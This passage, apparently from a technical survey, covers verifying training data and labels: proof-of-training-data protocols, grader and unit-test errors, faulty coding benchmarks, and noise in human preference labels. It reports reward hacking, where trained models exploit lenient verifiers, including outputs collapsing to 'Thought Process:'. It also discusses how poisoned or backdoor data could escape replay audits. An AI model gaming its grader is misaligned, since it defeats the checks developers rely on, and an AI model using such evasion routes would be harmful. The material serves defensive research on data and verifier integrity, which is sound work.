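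Tracking where data came from can't replace inspecting it. But tracking forces an attacker to put poisoned records under someone's account, where a filter and later investigators can examine them. That makes it worthwhile, as long as the attacker doesn't also control the log.

### Proving what a model trained on

A company may trust its own internal log, but a regulator or customer needs evidence that the model was trained on the logged data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this problem proof of training data. In their protocol, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier tests whether the data could have produced those checkpoints.

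Repeating the whole run would take too much computing, so the verifier repeats only a few segments and checks the rest with tests that need less. One test uses the fact that a model predicts a record unusually well just after training on it, an effect that gradually fades. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the records that supposedly came just before it, something in the reported training run is wrong. The protocol also derives the random order of the records from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one record changes the entire order, which makes it impractical to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the checkpoints. When run on a 1% sample of the data, these tests need about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

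In experiments with a small language model, the tests exposed checkpoints spliced together from two runs and data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't. Added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for records it doesn't know about. Rerunning a segment of training reveals the addition, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, so the protocol can't yet detect a planted backdoor. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training, so it doesn't cover a large part of alignment training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this gap and calls for research on the reverse problem, proving that a developer did *not* use a given dataset.

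Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, create evidence of provenance during training. For every update to the model, their software adds an entry to a signed, append-only record. Each entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The software then replays a random sample of updates to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded result. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

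With 1% of updates replayed, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The simulated cheating was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier to detect. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, the probability that *k* altered updates all escape replay is 0.99^*k*, which is 0.7% for 500 updates, 37% for 100 and 90% for 10. An attacker who could get the same effect from a few updates would be much more likely to escape detection.

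Liu and Sharma assume the trainer is malicious and controls the training code, data and storage. But the fast version of their system relies on a concealed program running on the trainer's own machines, and they assume the trainer can't forge, extract or modify it. A determined company or government might be able to.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that assumption. They use cryptography to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), they can certify that every training step used data the developer had committed to, for instance by publishing its hash. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, which is far smaller than current models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable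 AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to a fixed model. That would suit some alignment training, although the proof would not show whether the pairs were labelled correctly.

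## Label correctness when there is a reference answer

A signed log can prove that an answer key is the one the vendor delivered, but the key may still be wrong. In mathematics, programming and some factual research, answers can be compared with a reference answer. The program or model that makes the comparison is called a verifier. In a graded task the verifier is the grader, so its mistakes can reward wrong answers or leave right ones unrewarded.

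### What a pass establishes

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its format and compares it with the reference answer. The response passes if the two match under the matcher's rules. The matcher doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out will pass.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so a pass verifies the program only on those inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes how a wrong program can pass when the tests never run the part of the code that matters, or when they run it but accept output that is only superficially right.

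A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and tests every step against the rules of logic. This is the strongest guarantee available, but it covers only the formal statement, which someone had to translate from the original problem. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so no natural number is below 0, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of any conclusion about "every natural number below 0." *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. The survey also cites a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Lean can't detect that a translation has changed the question, so a person who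 understands both versions has to compare them.

A language model can also write grading code for a single task, such as a script that checks whether a report names the right three companies and cites a source for each. A report that passes meets the script's conditions, but those may differ from the task's requirements.

### Error rates of answer checkers

Gupta and Joshi collect rates of false passes (wrong answers accepted) and false alarms (right answers rejected), including these. (MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.)

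| Verifier | False passes | False alarms | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based matcher on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

*J* is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the errors are random, they multiply the signal the model learns from by *J*, so the model learns nothing when *J* is 0.

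Rule-based matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected correct answers more often as the models writing the answers got stronger, which is a concern because developers use these matchers to train stronger models.

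Many of these rejections result from how the answer is written, not from the mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four matchers on known answers rewritten without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were the same library with different settings, and they gave different results on 49.9% of the cases. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, often just a full stop after the answer. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures don't show how often correct answers are rejected in real training. *TinyV* (2025) examined real responses and attributes wrongful rejections to words mixed into the answer or the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite its audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

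Xin also found that one matcher wrongly accepts off-by-one answers when the numbers are large, because it allows a relative error of 0.0001. If the key is 500, it rejects 501, but if the key is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is off by exactly one part in ten thousand. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. An average error rate of 16% doesn't show that the errors depend on the size of the number.

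Language models handle unusual answer formats better than rules do, so Huang and colleagues had a small one recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned a verifier for this task. It did better than the small model on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the average score reached only 55.6.

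The kind of error matters more than the rate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lowered a model's MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, researchers planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it rewarded wrong answers containing "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The planted flaw did more damage because a model can learn to write a particular word but can't learn to cause random errors. Some language models used as verifiers accept a single colon as a response, and in training against one such verifier, 94% of the outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". A gold set for a verifier should therefore include blank answers, stray symbols and garbled text as well as ordinary mistakes.

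### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It has three tests:

- [1, 2, 3] should give 2
- [10, 40, 20] should give 20
- [5, 1, 9, 7] should give 7

A program that sorts the list and takes the second number from the end passes all three tests because none of them contains a repeated number. For [4, 9, 9], it incorrectly returns 9 instead of 4.

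In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the training software takes the group of programs that the model wrote for a task and turns their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is a group of eight programs, graded first with the three tests and then with [4, 9, 9] added as a fourth.

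| Program | Number in group | Advantage, three tests | Advantage, four tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes repeats, then sorts (right) | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Only sorts (wrong) | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Crashes (wrong) | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With three tests, training reinforces the wrong program exactly as much as the right one. If the model hadn't found the right program, the three wrong ones would each have had an advantage of +1.29, and everything the model learned from the task would have favoured the bug.

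In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. In 11.9% of the groups of programs where at least one passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extended tests.

The original tests did less harm than the example suggests. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the resulting model scored only 0.20 points below one trained with the extended tests. Zhang's evidence suggests that training mostly preserved mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it to seek out weak tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so a stronger model trained for longer could behave differently.

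The extended tests weren't a perfect reference either. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extended tests, invalid inputs or time limits. An earlier version of the audit rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%.

A developer can find tasks with weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones, and the tasks where this happened most were largely those where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data observed during this kind of training are generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a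 verifier accepts, so developers need separate evidence about which answers are correct.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

The most thorough audits of tests concern SWE-bench, a benchmark made from bug reports in open-source projects. A model writes a fix, called a patch, which must pass hidden tests from the original repair. Developers build training tasks in much the same way, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that covers both benchmark and training tasks. An automated attacker found known-wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened. It also found them for at least 25% of the tasks sampled from R2E-Gym, a training environment.

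Estimates of how many ordinary passing patches are wrong vary widely. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 92 wrong patches that had counted as passing on SWE-bench Verified and 170 on another subset, SWE-bench Lite. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 20%, but the accuracy of that figure depends on the new tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the first version of those tests had to be revised for 53 of the 500 tasks because it required details of the original fix.

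Existing tests have this fault too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about reading type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function another name. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that make working patches fail. OpenAI had picked those tasks because its o3 model often failed them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

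In training, tests like these reward a model for guessing or remembering the original author's choices. In one example from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 worked on a task whose tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups differed most on tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter passed, so both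 totals leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

Language models are good at spotting tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models the task description and the tests, but not the original fix, and flagged a task only if both models found a problem. Together, the models flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. On the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

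To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening a test can also let bad patches through, so for comparison they forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, where 29% of the failed patches then passed. The difference is good evidence that the flags are mostly right, but it would be a mistake to count all of the 61% as correct patches.

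### Grading code written by a model

Coding benchmarks at least start from tests that programmers wrote for a real project. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents, models that search the web and write reports with citations, and everything in its training tasks is generated, including the graders. For each objective task, one whose answer can be settled by outside evidence, a language model browses the web and builds a tree of criteria. A model then turns the tree into a question, and another writes a Python script that scores answers against the tree. Of 17,000 generated tasks, 5,934 passed the automatic filters.

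People then read 100 of the objective tasks and 100 open-ended ones. A single objective task could have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and could take over an hour to inspect. The grading code matched the criteria and the task in 97% of the objective tasks. One of the three failures had an answer written into the code, and two added requirements that weren't in the criteria. In the open-ended tasks, a language model uses a rubric to compare each report with a model-written reference report. The readers approved 96% of these rubrics.

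Xie and colleagues also compared 110 of the scripts' judgments with human ones. The judgments matched in 108 cases, and in the other two the scripts passed wrong answers. The false-pass rate depends on how many of the 110 answers were wrong. It would be 4% if 50 were wrong, but 20% if only ten were.

The audited tasks came from the fine-tuning data, which contains only tasks that the teacher model had solved according to the grading code. The 864 objective tasks it never solved went to reinforcement learning. Any task whose script had an impossible requirement would be among them, because no answer could pass. So the 97% probably overstates the quality of the grading code used in reinforcement learning, where quality matters most because the scripts determine the rewards. An earlier check of 50 scripts found two that wouldn't run and six with errors in how they applied the criteria.

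### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs exist only in ordinary language, which proof checkers cannot process, and experts have little time to read them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, for example at 5%, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

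Their method rests on the idea that it's easier to check a suspected error than to find one.

1. A language model splits the solution into halves and then quarters, and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. It always has the full solution in view.
2. A second model, the validator, judges each suspected error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial.
3. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. If the score reaches a threshold, the verifier rejects the solution.

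Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the validator on examples of substantial and harmless errors. When it could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it caught 89.6% of the invalid ones on Putnam100, a set of university competition problems, and 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, which uses research problems. The same base model, asked 16 times whether the whole solution was valid, caught 38.4% and 35.9%, respectively.

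The gain is large when valid solutions are rare. If one in a hundred is valid, an expert would read about 65 solutions for each valid one found using the simple vote on Putnam100, and about 12 using the trained validator.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested on. When they set the threshold on separate solutions, the untrained version caught 77.6% of the invalid Putnam solutions and rejected 4% of the valid ones. That is reassuring, but they don't report the same test for the trained version. The samples are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows the verifier to reject at most one.

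A 5% limit suits research, where discarding a rare valid proof is a serious loss. Someone filtering a large training set can usually tolerate losing more sound records. But on FirstProof-Eval, raising the limit to 10% increased the share of errors caught only from 62.3% to 62.7%. The first model probably never found the remaining errors, so changing the threshold would not catch them.

### When the reference answer is wrong

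While preparing their test data, Nie and colleagues re-examined 42 solutions that expert annotators had marked valid and found that five were invalid. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded steps in mathematical solutions. Training on false answers reduces accuracy and can sometimes cause misalignment far outside the subject of those answers.

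The classic statistical method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2021). It applies to data with a fixed set of labels, such as solution steps marked "right" or "wrong". For each record, a copy of a classifier that hasn't trained on that record predicts the probability of each label. Each label's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives it on records that carry it. If the threshold for "wrong" is 0.7, the method flags a step marked "right" that gets a probability of 0.75 for "wrong". Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many records just because the classifier is surer of one label than of another.

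*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets. Crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, and the paper estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets. With only about half of its flags confirmed, the method is useful for choosing which records a person should reread, but it is not accurate enough to delete records automatically.

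Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the true label and not on the particular record. Later work shows that this assumption can fail when a language model writes the labels, because its mistakes cluster on the questions that are hard for it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the wrong labels were a model's own wrong answers. A training correction that relies on the same assumption failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, and only checking the labels again helped. The experiment did not test confident learning. Confident learning is also of little use when the reference answer is a number or a program, because there is no fixed set of labels to choose from. When preference labels have no reference answer, a label it flags may only be an unusual opinion.

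Language models that read the record can check more kinds of data and give reasons for their flags, but their flags aren't necessarily right more often. At the error rates Aggarwal and Hu measured, just over half of the flags would be right in a dataset where 5% of the tasks were faulty.

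## Checking human preference labels

Most preference labels have no reference answer, so the usual check is to have a second person label the same pair and see whether the labels match. The match rate is easy to compute, but converting it into an error rate requires assumptions that often fail.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that each rater picks it with probability *p*, and that one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two raters then give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

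agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 93%, and a majority of five reaches 97%. (The equation has a second solution, 16%. Raters who misread the instructions and usually picked the worse answer would agree just as often.)

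Voting helps less if raters share mistakes. Suppose every rater mislabels the same tenth of the pairs, perhaps because the worse answer makes a confident false claim that nobody looks up. For two raters to agree on 73% of pairs, each must then be right on about 82% of the other pairs, which works out to 73% of all pairs. A majority vote of three raters would be right on only 82% of all pairs, and adding more raters could not raise that above 90%.

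The gain disappears if there is no right answer. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people split evenly by taste on the other 54%. Two raters will match on all of the 46% and half of the 54%, so they again agree on 73% of pairs. On the split pairs, a majority of three depends only on who was asked. Differing values can produce the same pattern. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists differing values, ambiguity and subjective interpretation among the reasons disagreement isn't always error.

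| Why raters disagree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Two panels of three agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent mistakes | 84% | 93% | 87% |
| Independent mistakes, and a tenth of pairs mislead everyone | 73% | 82% | 85% |
| Taste, on 54% of pairs | no right answer on those pairs | no right answer on those pairs | 73% |

A developer can measure the last column by collecting six labels per pair on a sample. This measurement separates differences in taste from independent mistakes fairly well, but it barely reveals shared mistakes. Finding those requires better-informed labels, such as those from specialists who look up the claims.

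### Published agreement rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects older figures for noise, meaning the share of labels that differ from a trusted label such as an expert's. It cites a 2023 range of 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The figures for reward models run from about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts to 37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

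Such figures overstate the error rate if the trusted labels can also be wrong. Two raters who are each independently wrong on 16% of pairs will disagree on 27% of them, so treating one rater as the expert would put the other's error rate at 27%.

Some newer agreement rates are higher. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60–75% range it uses for comparison. Language models agreed with each other on more than 90%, but they may make the same mistakes.

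*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports only 59% agreement on 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Two students from a group of 33 computer science students labelled each pair, choosing A, B or neither. Much of the gap from 80% comes from the "neither" option, since the two students picked opposite answers on only 19% of pairs. The published figures imply that when both students chose A or B, they agreed about 72% of the time. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare unless the tasks offered the same choices.

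### Items, raters and task design

Dsouza and Kovatchev examined whether disagreement comes from the pairs, the people or the task setup. They had the same students also score each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, at a different time. When converted into preferences, a student's scores matched that student's direct choices on 60% of pairs. Two different students' direct choices matched on 59%, so changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing the person.

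Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual pairs. They called a case ambiguous when two students' verdicts were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. Pairs that were hard in themselves should have been ambiguous in both formats, but the two sets of ambiguous cases had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets.

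That conclusion is plausible, but two raters per pair are too few to establish it. Two raters agree half the time on a pair that splits people evenly, so even if exactly the same pairs were hard in both formats, many would look ambiguous in only one.

Removing the ambiguous pairs raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. Removing the pairs with the largest disagreements will raise agreement whatever caused the disagreements, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

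Asking people for their reasons gives more direct evidence. Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared the HH-RLHF labels with the preferences of eight highly ranked reward models in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). On 7% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the human choice, and on another 19%, only one to three did. Three people then reread 160 pairs and explained their verdicts, which could include "both are good" or "both are bad". The table lists the causes of two problems: labels that all eight models and most of the readers disagreed with, and disagreement among the readers.

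| Cause | Labels that models and readers opposed | Pairs on which readers disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 2% |
| The question depends on personal taste | 6% | 28% |
| Readers used different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Readers set different thresholds | 6% | 37% |
| Both answers were harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both answers were false or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

Disagreement between people rarely meant that a label was a mistake, but unanimous opposition from the models usually did. In one such case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeller preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. The percentages for the first group are rough because they come from a sample of only 40 pairs, but the difference between 64% and 2% is too large to dismiss.

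A second vote is therefore a poor way to find mislabelled pairs, because it mostly reveals differences in taste and standards. Yeh and colleagues would have missed these differences if they had forced their readers to choose between A and B.

### Contradictions between neighbouring records

Searches for duplicates miss contradictory labels like those on the two questions about drinking after ibuprofen, where one label favours a cautious answer and the other a breezy one. In a July 2026 audit, Song and colleagues at Google searched for such conflicts among the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF.

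1. For each pair, software finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. A language model reads the conversation and both answers, and the software records the probability that the model gives to the human's choice.
3. The software repeats this with one neighbour and its label shown first as an example, for each of the 15 neighbours in turn.
4. It averages the shifts in log probability and compares the result with the averages of the surrounding pairs.

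The shift for one neighbour is

log P(human's choice, after seeing the neighbour) − log P(human's choice)

If the neighbours' labels favour cautious responses and this label favours a breezy one, the examples lower the probability of the recorded choice, so the shift is negative. A large positive shift is also suspicious, because it usually means that the model initially gave the human's choice a very low probability, which the examples could only raise. The audit flagged 8,500 pairs across both extremes. Simpler filters that score each pair alone missed over 99% of the confirmed faults in the negative group.

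Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had lowered its probability most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It judged the label wrong in 32.4% of the flagged records and in 14.9% of randomly chosen records that went through the same comparison.

Flagging roughly doubles the share of reviewed records that are found to be faulty, but it leaves most faults in the data. If 14.9% of all records are faulty by Gemini's standard, that is about 24,000 records, and the audit found only 3,873 of them.

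The same idea works on scores. In HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single answers from 0 to 4, two users asked for studies to support a student project on reporting road problems. One answer listed publications that the researchers couldn't verify and got a 4, while the other cited equally unverifiable statistics and got a 1.

Contradictions in HH-RLHF can be less clear-cut. In one example from its test set, a user who had been drinking felt fine to drive, and the labeller preferred a reply that suggested trying the car first. The neighbour that supposedly exposed this label as wrong was a request for help cheating on a drink-driving charge, where the labeller had preferred a refusal. The first label is terrible, but the second doesn't strictly contradict it. Gemini could have flagged the first label without seeing the neighbour.

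### How far to trust the audit

No person relabelled the training records, so the 32.4% and the 14.9% are both rates at which one language model flagged them. The comparison between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because a model that is too strict would inflate both.

For the test set, Song and colleagues gave the flagged pairs to two more judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges, including Gemini, gave the same verdict on only 48% of 448 pairs. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. If the judges had given verdicts at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 33% of pairs. The average kappa between two judges, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.2. Of the 191 test records that Gemini called faulty, at least two judges called 118 faulty, and all three called 38 faulty.

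Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to strictness. Gemini was fairly consistent, giving the same answer on 91% of the training pairs it judged twice. But a developer who used Gemini to decide which labels to flip would flip a different set than one who used Claude.

A model trained with DPO on the original dataset learned to rank the recorded choice first for 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong, so it tended to learn the opposite of those labels. This confirms that they conflict with the rest of the data, but not that they are wrong, since a sincere minority opinion would conflict in the same way.

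Repairing the labels had little effect on the trained model. The repair flipped 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which Gemini had rejected both labels. The table shows how often each model ranked the human's choice first on the original test set.

| Training data | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 68.54% |
| Original labels | 68.45% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, except those with rare prompts | 68.79% |
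| Repaired labels, one run | 68.55% |
| Repaired labels, another run | 68.96% |

The gain of 0.5 to 0.6 points that Song and colleagues report comes from the better of their two runs trained on repaired labels. The other run did no better than the base model, but it used an earlier build of the training software, so the comparison isn't perfect. They also continued training from a shared checkpoint five times with repaired labels and five times with the original ones. The runs with repaired labels scored 0.15 points higher on a corrected test set. They scored 3.6 points higher on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had flipped, and each of them beat every run with the original labels. Gemini also produced the labels for those test pairs, so part of the 3.6-point gain may just be closer agreement with Gemini.

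An earlier cleaning of HH-RLHF looks much more successful. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on their cleaned version won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and the 77% includes ties, so the two results measure different things.

### Whether a rating reflects a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters sometimes have no real preference for a label to match. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they choose differently when the same odds are described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". *Position* sorts responses into four types. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. Each example shows the scores that one person gave the same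 answer on different occasions.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | Ask the same question again later | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question but keep its meaning | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
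| Measurement artefact | Inattention or a misunderstood task | Swap the order of the answers, and look for high scores on obvious failures | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be settled | Check that it survives the other tests and fits the rater's answers to related questions | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

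Developers should drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task or screen the raters where there are artefacts. Only genuine preferences are suitable for training as they stand. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests miss consistent differences in how raters interpret a term. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and another always takes it to mean "informative", both will pass every consistency test. Finding such differences takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

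The tests also don't sort responses as neatly as the table suggests. The Kanye scores came from repeating a question, which is meant to reveal non-attitudes, but the researchers called them a constructed preference. They reasoned that people plausibly have views on Kanye, whereas nobody has views on a greeting. This is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' judgement about what people could care about.

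The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 19.9%. But in an appendix check that used a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent. In 71 of the 136 cases, the chatbot's answers weren't identical and may have deserved different scores. The prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same in 44 cases, and the researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common each type is among labels in general.

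In a different dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so using a larger panel wouldn't cancel out the effect of inconsistency.

The 18.6% is not an error rate. The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary over random sets of prompts. But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who separates mild cases from severe ones may look inconsistent. The size of the effect is also hard to check, because the appendix counts 17 flipped prompts in simulated panels of five consistent raters but gives no total. The result still shows that harm labels from small panels depend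 heavily on who is on the panel.

Rewording the prompts had a clearer effect on the ratings. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to essentially the same request in other words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't use them to pick consistent raters in advance. They can instead measure each rater's consistency by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the standard error for someone who is consistent 80% of the time is about nine percentage points, so the test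 can identify people who answer at random but can't rank the rest.

### What label noise does to the trained model

Random errors in preference labels do surprisingly little harm until there are a lot of them. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and dialogue. They took the "true" preferences from a larger reward model and corrupted a chosen share of them. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's output beat that of the same model before preference training.

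When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but it did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theory that fits this curve. If a share *ε* of labels is flipped at random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2ε of the total. When preferred and rejected answers are hard for the model to tell apart, the number of pairs needed to keep errors low grows at least in proportion to

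1 / (1 − 2ε)²

Compared with perfect labels, 10% noise requires about 1.6 times as many pairs, 30% noise about 6 times as many, and 40% noise about 25 times as many. When the answers are easy to tell apart and there are enough pairs, accuracy stays high until the noise is close to 50%.

Im and Li's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model support this. They trained it to recognise statements that express particular attitudes, and flipped some of the labels. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels for a willingness to make "acausal trades", which it represented very distinctly, than for a desire to remove safety precautions, which it didn't. So there is no single tolerable noise rate for all preference data. Im and Li suggest measuring, before training starts, how well the chosen model separates the two kinds of answer.

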